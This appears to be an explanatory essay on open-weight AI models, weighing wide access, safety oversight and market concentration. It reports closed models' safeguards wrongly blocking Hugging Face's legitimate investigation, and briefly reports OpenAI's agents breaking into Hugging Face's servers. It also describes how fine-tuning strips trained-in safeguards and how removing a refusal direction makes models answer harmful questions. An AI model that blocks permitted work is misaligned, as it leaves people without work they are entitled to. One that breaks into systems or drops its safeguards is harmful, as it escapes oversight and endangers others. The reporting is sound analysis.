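# Open AI models, safety oversight and the concentration of control

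## What is an open AI model, and what is the argument about?

An open AI model, in the loosest and most common sense, is one that anyone may download, run and change on their own computers. Most people who use AI never do this. They use apps such as ChatGPT, whose models stay on computers the owner controls. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over whether the most capable models should be available for download. Much of the argument follows from what a model physically is.

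### What the weights are, and what their holder can do

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly small amount of code that runs them. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. This repeats across an enormous body of writing. GPT-2, the model that started the dispute, had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Anyone who has the file can run or alter the model without repeating the training.

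A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a model as a hidden procedure that takes in a user's text and returns text. This procedure may include several models, with processing before and after them. The paper defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model works with), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Users can then see the probability that the model gives to every possible next piece of text, whereas customers of a closed model see only the text it returns.

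That matters a good deal to a scientist, but simpler differences drive the political argument. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on private hardware, so that no company sees the requests. They can fine-tune it, or train it further to suit a task or change its behaviour. They can also copy it, give it away, and keep using it even if its developer later regrets the release. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. With a closed model, a company controls the customer's dealings with the helper, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

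Downloading also weakens safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer trains some safeguards into the weights and places others around the model, such as filters on requests and answers or bans on abusive accounts. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to install the filters or enforce the bans. The trained-in safeguards come with the file, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a malicious user can secretly remove them by fine-tuning. While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can update the filters, watch for abuse, revoke access or shut the system down. The developer can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible.

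### The steps between closed and open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed, where nobody outside the company can use the model, to fully open, where the developer publishes everything. The table divides this range slightly differently, starting at the point where outsiders first get access.

| Step | What the user gets | What the developer can still do |
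|---|---|---|
| App | A finished product, such as a chat window | Filter and log requests, change the model, close the account |
| API | A connection through which the user's own software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version of the model, which stays on the developer's servers | The same, and refuse or delete the customised version |
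| Restricted weights | The file itself, for recipients whom the developer approves | Choose the recipients and hold them to a contract |
| Open weights | The file, for anyone | Enforce the licence, if there is one to enforce |
| Open source with data and code | The file, the training code and the training data or a detailed account of it | The same |

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model to some extent while the developer keeps the model file. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) cites GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune on their own data through the company's API from August 2023.

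*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and as a description of access that is right. As a description of control it can mislead. A developer that moves from an app to an API, or from an API to hosted fine-tuning, can move back the next day. A developer that publishes weights cannot, and for that reason Zhang draws a single line across the spectrum at the point of public download. An open release, meaning the publication of a model's weights for anyone to download, crosses that line whatever else the developer withholds. (A closed model, for its part, stays closed only while its owner's security holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.)

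### Why most "open" models are not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a counterpart for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it, changed or unchanged. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data information covers where all the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale. The developer does not have to publish the training data itself.

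Some models miss this standard because of their licences. Tech Newsday's *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported that Meta presented Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, but the licence forbade using it to train other language models and required special permission for any service with more than 700 million monthly users. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes the same complaint about Llama 3.x and adds that the newer terms exclude people in the European Union. Meta rejected the OSI's definition as soon as it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024).

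A model can have a permissive licence even if its training code and data are not available. Some models in the Chinese Qwen family carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence (The Legal 500, *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI*, 2026). *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the published documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about training, and the Qwen entries met between three and five. None of the 27 open-weight entries met the criteria for access to training code or for data that others could replicate. The best open-weight entry scored 10 and the worst open-source entry scored 14, partly because the study used the availability of code and data to sort the models. Its comparison within model families avoids this problem and shows no general trend towards more disclosure. DeepSeek's successive entries, for example, scored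 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

The Open Source Initiative met the same obstacle in 2024, when volunteers tested drafts of its definition on 13 systems that their makers called open. It reports that most of the volunteers could not find the documents they needed to finish the review. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked required components.

Some critics think the definition is so strict that it excludes models that contribute a good deal to open development, while advocates of open data object that a system can qualify even if its training data is unpublished. *MusGO* (2025) records both complaints. The OSI's own account gives the second group some support. The OSI tested whether a definition that did not require the dataset would include Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Grok, Phi and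 Llama. The drafters seem to have based the definition partly on which models they hoped to include and exclude.

The label matters little to many users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Its members know what is missing from most releases and argue about it, but they accept that they could never retrain a large model from scratch, so a full training pipeline would be of little practical use to most of them. The missing parts still matter to anyone who wants to check what a model learned from, and the label has legal value because the EU's AI Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some of its duties. In the argument over danger and power, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them can run and alter a model even if its training data remains secret.

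### Three aims, and what GPT-2 cost each of them

The argument is about three aims. Wide access means that people, firms, researchers and states can use and adapt capable models. Safety oversight is the ability of a developer, regulator or independent body to test a model, watch its use and intervene. Dispersed control is the opposite of concentration of control, in which a few companies, people or states can decide which AI systems exist and who may use them. Wide access does not imply dispersed control, because a company can sell an API to a billion people without giving up any control.

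OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows how serving one aim can undermine another. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that the model could write coherent paragraphs and that it would withhold the weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that others would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate people and automate spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size and said that the delay would give the AI community time to discuss the implications. This served oversight but limited access, and outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results, as VentureBeat observed at the time. It also concentrated control. In May OpenAI began to share the larger versions with partners in the AI and security communities, so one company chose who could study the risk it had announced.

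The benefit to oversight was also limited. VentureBeat reported that by August five organisations had told OpenAI they had replicated the model. In November OpenAI published the full version, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But its partners at the Middlebury Institute had already shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and after the full release nobody could stop a downloader from doing so. OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and conceded that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade detection.

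### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it treated publication as a safety decision, which AI researchers had seldom done before. In releasing a mid-sized version in May 2019, it argued in part that many others could already train something similar. This introduced a way of reasoning that is still used. It is now called marginal risk, meaning the extra risk a release creates given what people could already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

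With its Llama models, Meta made open release a corporate strategy. Fortune (2024) describes the release of Llama 2 as a crossroads for the company, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a more open ecosystem would let more developers build with the technology and so "unlock more progress". Meta released the Llama 3 models in April and July 2024, and the largest of them matched or beat closed rivals on several benchmarks. The argument now concerned frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Critics could no longer assume that commercial interest would keep the weights of such models private. Supporters faced the problem that it was unclear how far open release disperses control when one of the world's largest technology companies makes the model and writes the licence.

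In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers, under the permissive MIT licence. Until then, people in Washington, at least, could discuss open release mainly as a choice for American companies. After R1, if an American developer withheld its weights, the only effect might be to send users to a Chinese model, and concentration of control became a question about countries as well as firms. Researchers say China's embrace of open weights is helping it catch up with the United States in capability, CBS News reports.

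OpenAI resumed publishing language model weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, which was far more capable than a model it had held back in 2019 over concerns about spam and fake news. According to Zhang, the company examined how gpt-oss would stand up to tampering before releasing it. It also tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, were already available to download and did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and the company went ahead.

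The large Chinese models of 2026 pushed this further. Zhang writes, citing the developers, that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January, set the best results of its day in searching and browsing the web. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, which followed later in the year, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outdid Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they bear on the capability lag, the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability. The research institute Epoch AI had put that lag at six months to a year.

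In July of the same year, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, but their safeguards misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead.

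## Who controls frontier AI now, and why did the UN Secretary-General object?

Other companies had written the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigation, and Hugging Face could not change them. Five months earlier, on 19 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had made a broader complaint about who makes such decisions. He was speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first AI summit in the global South.

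### The New Delhi speech

In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), Guterres argued that the future of AI should not be decided by a handful of countries or left "to the whims of a few ...". He said "AI must belong to everyone" while discussing a new UN scientific panel on AI, and presented its 40 members, from many regions and disciplines, as embodying that idea.

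The Secretary-General asked governments, companies and civil society to contribute to the panel's work. He wanted countries to agree on common safety measures through a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He also asked for clean power for data centres, investment in workers, and protection from exploitation and manipulation, especially for children.

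So "belong" meant a voice in the rules and the means to use the technology. Guterres does not mention open-source or open-weight models in the speech, or ask any company to publish one. Press reports made this less clear. In the AFP report that Malay Mail ran as *UN chief warns AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few'* (2026), the purpose of the fund is to ensure "open access" to AI, which is the news agency's phrase. NDTV Profit's *Can't Leave AI To Whims Of Few Billionaires* (2026), which drew on AFP, attributed the call for open access to Guterres. In the UN text he asks for AI to be "accessible to everyone", and a cheap API could meet that demand without any company releasing model weights.

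### How the complaint developed

Guterres had earlier raised concerns about wide access to AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered that July at the Council's first debate on AI, he gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public, AI tools could move around the world and leave very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree that had few parallels in other strategic technologies. Critics of open release share his concern about tools that are widely available and hard to trace, while its supporters share his concern about the dominance of private companies.

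From 2024, Guterres put more weight on concentration. That September, he told a workshop in Shanghai that AI capacities lay with "a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries" (UN Geneva, 2024). His deputy, Amina Mohammed, used the same words that month in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, and added that the leaders of these companies were all men. In Paris in February 2025, Guterres spoke of people rather than companies. The English version of *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit* places the power of AI in the hands of "a few", but he delivered the passage in French and said "une poignée de personnes" (a handful of people). In New Delhi a year later, he referred to billionaires.

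The Secretary-General's language grew stronger during 2026. In Geneva in July, he described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In September, he told the UN General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Louis, 2026, *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). In November, weeks before he was due to leave office, he told reporters at a summit in Barbados that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*).

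Guterres makes two objections in these speeches. The first is that poor countries lack the means to use AI. In Shanghai in July 2026, according to UN News (2026), he noted that a third of humanity was still offline, while a small number of countries and companies held most of the computing power, expertise and investment. The second is that the people who decide how AI develops are accountable to too few others. In the September speech covered by ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, he said the danger is "technology without accountability". Money for chips and training could help poor countries use AI, but it would not make any developer more accountable.

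### What the concentration figures count

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Guterres praised in New Delhi, published a preliminary report in July 2026. The report gives figures for three different measures of concentration in 2025.

The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. (A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to train or run models.) These figures count public and private clusters by the country they are in, so a cluster in the United States counts as American even if a German company rents it. They therefore show which government has jurisdiction over the machines better than they show who uses them. They also leave out clusters that their owners have kept secret.

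The second figure is a count of notable AI models. Institutions in the United States produced 59, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. The United States therefore produced 55% of the total, well below its share of computing power, and China produced 33%, more than double its share of computing power. Chinese developers may get more out of their chips, train smaller models, or use clusters missing from the computing figure. The shares may also differ because the model count gives a record-breaking system the same weight as one that barely qualified as notable.

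Private companies produced 91% of those notable models. This is weak evidence of concentration, because the share would be the same whether three companies or ninety had built them, but it does show how little universities and public bodies now contribute. The panel concludes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards, access and release.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

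In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan wrote that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI models through APIs in working products. He credits the figure to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, and cites it in an argument for open weights. Kostanyan is AI governance lead at Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

Menlo Ventures' *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of American companies' spending on AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo also describes these shares as usage. In November 2025 it surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies and asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the results with published financial data where it could.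 Kostanyan's article mentions that the figures cover only the United States, but the summary attached to it does not. The estimate excludes people who use a chat app, and it may undercount companies that run downloaded models on their own machines and so have no API bill. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

Other estimates give different shares. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% in total. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, found 55% for OpenAI, 13% for Google and only 7% for Anthropic in its own data for September 2025, and concluded that the market was fragmenting. These sources disagree widely about which company leads, but in all of them the three together hold about three-quarters of the market or more. The UN panel, which looks at the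 whole world, reports that the three largest sellers of models through APIs hold over 60%. The evidence that a few companies dominate the market is much stronger than the evidence for the 88% figure.

This dominance does not protect any one company. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% to 88%. Customers were evidently willing to change supplier, but most of them moved among these three companies.

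### Why so few companies can compete

The first obstacle is the cost of training. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it attracts, so a company with a hundred million users can spread a cost that a company with ten thousand could not afford. The panel describes these economies of scale as unprecedented. It cites estimates that the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, around three times what the rest of the world spends. The panel suggests that even countries may have to form coalitions to afford the data, computing power, energy and staff.

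Money also has to find chips to buy, and the supply of chips runs through a few companies. At three steps of the supply chain one company holds 80% or more of the world market:

- ASML, in Europe, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced chips.
- Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI chips.

Three suppliers account for more than 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, and three companies account for more than 60% of the cloud computing market. Only one company in the list is American, so the United States depends on foreign firms for the hardware in its many clusters.

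Data and talent are harder to measure. The panel reports that high-quality data labelled by people is running short, and that developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is generated by computers. This favours companies that already own a strong model to generate it. Frontier research requires large amounts of computing power, and the panel warns that countries without their own AI infrastructure risk losing their engineers.

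Access to earlier models also matters because they can help build later ones. According to the panel, developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up the next generation of models. A company that keeps its best model for internal use would then build its next one with better tools than its rivals could buy. If the advantage compounds, today's leaders will become harder to catch.

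The causes of concentration make it very expensive to join the leading group, but so far they have not fixed its membership. OpenAI led the enterprise market by a wide margin in 2023 and lost that lead within two years. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 in China, which has 15% of the computing power the panel counted. The company says the model beats some of the best American models at certain tasks.

### What harm concentration could do

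People who object to concentration often have different harms in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

**High prices.** Sellers with few competitors can charge more than a competitive market would allow. The panel warns that businesses outside the AI industry would also pay these higher prices, and that governments that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of a few firms. This is mostly a forecast. Menlo expected the cost of running models to keep falling in 2026, which would be unlikely if the leading companies were already exploiting their position. But it also judged that customers who use AI for coding care little about price and will pay more for performance, so a company with a clear technical lead could probably raise its prices.

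**Dependence on a supplier.** Low prices do not guarantee continued access. Kostanyan points out that an outage, a price change, a regulator's order or a new policy at a few closed developers would affect every business that had built on their models. The stakes are higher for countries. The panel writes that the ability to withdraw computing support gives coercive power, and it warns that countries which rely on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. A supplier can also cause harm unintentionally, as the closed developers did when they obstructed Hugging Face's investigators.

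**Political influence.** Companies with this much control over an important technology can shape the rules that govern them. The panel raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen when a regulator depends on a company for its facts, because it is then in a weak position to challenge that company. The panel notes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

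The models themselves offer a more direct way to influence opinion, since more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Research cited by the panel found that further training after a model's initial training can make it up to 51% more persuasive. Whoever controls that training could use it to promote a candidate or a policy. Developers therefore have the means to influence opinion on a large scale, but the finding is not evidence that any of them has done so.

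**Private decisions about public risks.** This is the harm closest to what Guterres meant by an experiment without consent. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but the panel notes that they define those levels themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. In April 2026 developers gave only a select group of organisations access to models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Restriction may well have been the right decision, but the developers still decided which organisations could start repairing their software early, and everyone else had to accept their choice.

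A decision to publish weights can impose risks on the public in the same way. When OpenAI released gpt-oss despite the biological risk, the people who might suffer from its misuse had no more say than they would have had over a closed model. More competition would probably lower prices and give customers alternatives. Without outside review, it would also increase the number of companies making such decisions on their own.

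### Do a few billionaires decide?

The evidence supports Guterres well on countries and fairly well on companies, but it doesn't establish his claim about "billionaires". The panel and Menlo count clusters, models and sales by country or firm, and none of their figures measures how much power any individual has inside a firm.

Testing the word requires finding out who holds voting control at each of the main developers. Voting control is the power to win a vote of the owners and, usually, to choose the board of directors that appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Wealth is an unreliable guide to who has it. A company can issue some shares with more votes than others, so a founder with a small stake may be able to outvote everyone else. An investor who has made billions from a company may have no vote in it.

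What needs fixing depends on who holds the votes. If one person controls most of the votes at a leading developer, that person can replace directors who object to the release of a dangerous model, and "whims" is a fair word for the risk. If the votes are spread among many funds, employees and other companies, a rich chief executive can be overruled and fired. The problem then is that all of these people may profit from the same decision. Rules on share structure would help with a single dominant owner but would do little about a group of owners who agree.

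The panel includes two questions about control among those that may need deeper study: who owns the chain from chips to models, and who determines access to it. Until someone answers them for each developer, Guterres's September phrase, "private corporations and individuals", is easier to defend than the one he used in New Delhi.

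## What do people gain when model weights are published?

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run the model and sell access to it, and lets users run it themselves. It does not change who holds the votes at the company that trained the model. The gain economists have measured best is a lower price.

### Prices when many companies sell the same model

Only a closed model's developer, or a partner it licenses, can sell access to the model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, give the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which five outlets offered at identical prices, presumably because Anthropic set them. But anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and 16 companies were competing to sell access to DeepSeek-V3.

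Nagle and Yue took their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many hosts and handles a little under 1% of the market. In the summer of 2025 its users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Part of that gap could be because the open models were weaker. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models with similar benchmark scores and still found the open ones about 90% cheaper. They also found that the number of hosts rose from 27 to 90 during 2025.

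It is less clear how much of the price gap comes from competition. Open models with more hosts tended to cost less, but the correlation Nagle and Yue report is weak (-0.23). Hosts can also charge less because they pay for chips and electricity but not for training, which the developer has already paid for. Low prices for new models therefore depend on developers continuing to find reasons to give their models away.

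Open weights don't guarantee a low price either. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at about half the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model used unusually many tokens to reach its answers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, calculates that running the same set of tests cost only 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the same open model can also differ in quality, speed and availability between hosts.

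### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much users could save by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use on OpenRouter and looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Where they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's use moved to it. This would have cut total spending by between 57% and 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose when several open models qualified. They applied the median reduction, about 71%, to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, which gave savings of $24.8 billion for the year.

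This is money that users did not save. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, points out, and it treats a higher benchmark score as proof of a better product. Customers who stayed with closed models may have wanted reliability or a contract, which benchmarks don't measure. (Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.)

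A second calculation in the same paper gives a closer estimate of what people gained. If open models had not existed, and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well, they would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more. That is at most about a twentieth of the headline figure, because few people used open models and developers of closed models also sell cheap models.

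The gain has probably grown since then. In 2025 open models handled about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned about 4% of its revenue. Taboga estimates that the share of tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, but use of these models nearly tripled because total traffic grew almost eightfold. The open share is smaller than the remaining 77%, which includes closed models from other companies, and OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch models. Tokens are also a poor guide to spending. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that users gave open models mostly high-volume, low-value work and paid more for closed models when the task mattered.

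### Revolut's 90%

Revolut, a British digital bank, claims a larger saving than any of these studies would suggest for a typical customer. Since April 2026, its roughly 2,000 engineers have written code mainly with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The bank runs the model on 56 Nvidia chips. David Abitbol, who manages the bank's AI infrastructure, says this costs about 30 cents per million tokens and has cut the bill by 90%, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*.

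Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* cites an analysis that found the 90% figure leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring. Abitbol has not said whether Revolut owns or rents the chips. CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* cites an estimate that they would cost $1.7 million to $2.2 million to buy.

The claim is believable if the bill covers little besides the chips. Revolut had earlier given each engineer a budget of $300 a month for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*. For 2,000 engineers, that comes to $7.2 million a year. The chips, written off over three years, would cost $570,000 to $730,000 a year, about a tenth as much.

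Revolut might have made much of the saving without running the model itself. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build climate models, used GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, and a run with 65.4 million input tokens cost $21.48, or about 33 cents per million. The host kept the price down through caching, which reuses work already done on text that the agent sends repeatedly. Coding agents resend a lot of text as well, though Revolut's workload may differ in other ways.

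Abitbol's claims about productivity are weaker. He says coding time fell by 60% after the switch, but the engineers received unlimited tokens at the same time. In the OpenAI customer story *How Revolut raises ambition without lowering the bar*, he credits OpenAI's coding tool with a reduction of 30–60%.

### When does it pay to run the model yourself?

Suppose a public agency wants a model to summarise case files and draft letters, and input makes up nine-tenths of its tokens. It could buy a server with eight chips of the kind Revolut uses. At the middle of the estimate above, the chips would cost about $280,000, or a little over $90,000 a year for three years. If the rest of the server, electricity and space cost another $70,000 a year, and two engineers cost $240,000 a year, the agency would pay about $400,000 a year however much it used the model.

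If it pays by the token instead, its average price per million tokens is 0.9 times the input price plus 0.1 times the output price. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30, that is $7.50. The two options then cost the same at about 53 billion tokens a year ($400,000 divided by $7.50 per million). The table shows the same calculation for other models, at the July 2026 list prices that Taboga gives.

| Alternative to the agency's own server | Average price per million tokens | Yearly volume above which the server is cheaper |
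|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $14.00 | 29 billion tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $7.50 | 53 billion tokens |
| Grok 4.5 (closed) | $2.40 | 167 billion tokens |
| GLM-5.2 (open, through an API) | $1.70 | 235 billion tokens |

At 10,000 tokens a request, 53 billion tokens is about eleven requests per working day from each of 2,000 employees. One server could probably handle that. The requests would arrive at about 0.7 a second in office hours, and Xataka reports that Revolut's 56 chips, seven times as many as the server would have, handled more than eight requests a second after engineers tuned them. At 235 billion tokens, the agency would probably need more servers, which would raise the threshold further.

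Salaries affect the threshold more than chips do. If the agency could borrow engineers from another department at no cost, the threshold against GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from 53 billion tokens to 21 billion. Caching raises the threshold, because a discount on repeated text makes the API cheaper. Hardware may also become more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

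All of this assumes that GLM is good enough for the agency's work. If it is, and cost is the only concern, the agency should usually let another company host it. Running its own server makes sense if the agency uses the model very heavily or wants something a host cannot provide.

### Local languages and local services

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, list some of those other benefits in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). One is that people can adapt open weights to languages and professional tasks that commercial developers neglect. The framework makes this point in general terms, and Z.ai has a stake in it, but two African organisations have described adapting open weights in this way.

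Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs a text-message service called PROMPTS for pregnant women and new mothers. In 2023 it trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili, and it later adapted Llama models to answer the mothers' questions. Besides the weights, Jacaranda needed Swahili text, a collection of real questions, help-desk staff for the cases a model should not handle, and a service that women already used on basic phones.

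In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI used Alibaba's Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, a pair of models for the country's many languages, and released them in 2025. Several of these languages have very little text online, so Sunbird had to collect material before training. It also needed specialists and computing power. A government with free weights but no such team would have gained very little.

Hosted fine-tuning can do part of this job, but the customer can adapt only the models that the developer offers for the purpose and cannot change the tokenizer. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits text in languages like these into more pieces, and each piece costs money.

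### Confidential data

A hospital that processes patient records through a closed model's API is sending them to another company. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the records can stay there, and the model can keep working if the internet connection fails. Nagle told Eastwood that many companies mistakenly fear that using an open model makes their data public.

The hospital gets this benefit only if it runs the model itself or controls the machines that do. If it uses one of the cheap hosts on OpenRouter, the records go to a third party, just as they would with a closed model. Users therefore usually can't get both the lowest price and the best confidentiality, although advocates of open weights often list the two together.

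Keeping data in-house doesn't satisfy every legal requirement. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need audit records and a supplier they can hold liable. A downloaded model comes with neither, so a hospital that uses one has to take on the responsibility itself or pay someone else to.

### Access that nobody can withdraw

Customers of closed models depend on the supplier for access, and some have already lost it. Digitalic reports that in June 2026 a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks. Customers whose services ran on those models had to wait or find a substitute. Nobody else could have switched off a model on a customer's own servers, and Hugging Face relied on this independence after the July break-in.

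In a World Economic Forum article, Kostanyan likens this to the difference between renting and owning. The comparison is fair for the file, but its owner still needs chips, electricity and people, which others can withhold. A downloaded copy also lacks information about later events unless someone supplies it, and getting a better model requires further training or a published successor.

Even so, the right to keep an old model can matter a lot to an organisation that needs stable behaviour more than the newest features. Publishing the weights also helps customers who never download them, because if one host fails or raises its price, they can use the same model through another.

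### Research on what happens inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. An API does not reveal these, but a researcher with the weights can record them, change some and see whether the answer changes. This is a much better way to test what caused an answer than asking the model to explain it.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found a single pattern in each model's activations that largely governed whether it refused a request. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful questions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The finding showed both researchers and people who wanted to remove the trained-in safeguards how shallow those safeguards were.

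Published weights let people outside the companies examine a model, and other teams can check the results on exactly the same model. Those results may not hold for a closed model that its developer trained differently.

### Would a cheap API do just as well?

For most people, access to a model through an API would be enough. Someone who wants help with a letter gains nothing from weights that need a server to run, and most firms have no staff to look after one. Many users of open models reach them through APIs anyway. Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation also supports this view, since it implies that in 2025 cheap closed models could have replaced open ones at fairly modest extra cost.

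That calculation assumes the prices of closed models would stay the same, but if open models disappeared, the remaining sellers would have less reason to keep prices low. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Developers that know their customers can switch like this have to consider it when setting prices, so API access may be cheap partly because models can be downloaded, even though most users don't need to download them. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do restrain closed prices in this way, but they could not measure the effect or rule out other explanations, such as developers selling cheaply for now to drive out rivals.

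A low price also doesn't help a clinic that is not allowed to send records abroad, or a researcher who needs the model's activations. Such users are a small minority of AI users. But some, like Jacaranda, run services for many others, so counting downloads or self-hosted models will understate how many people benefit.

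## Does publishing weights spread power, or only access?

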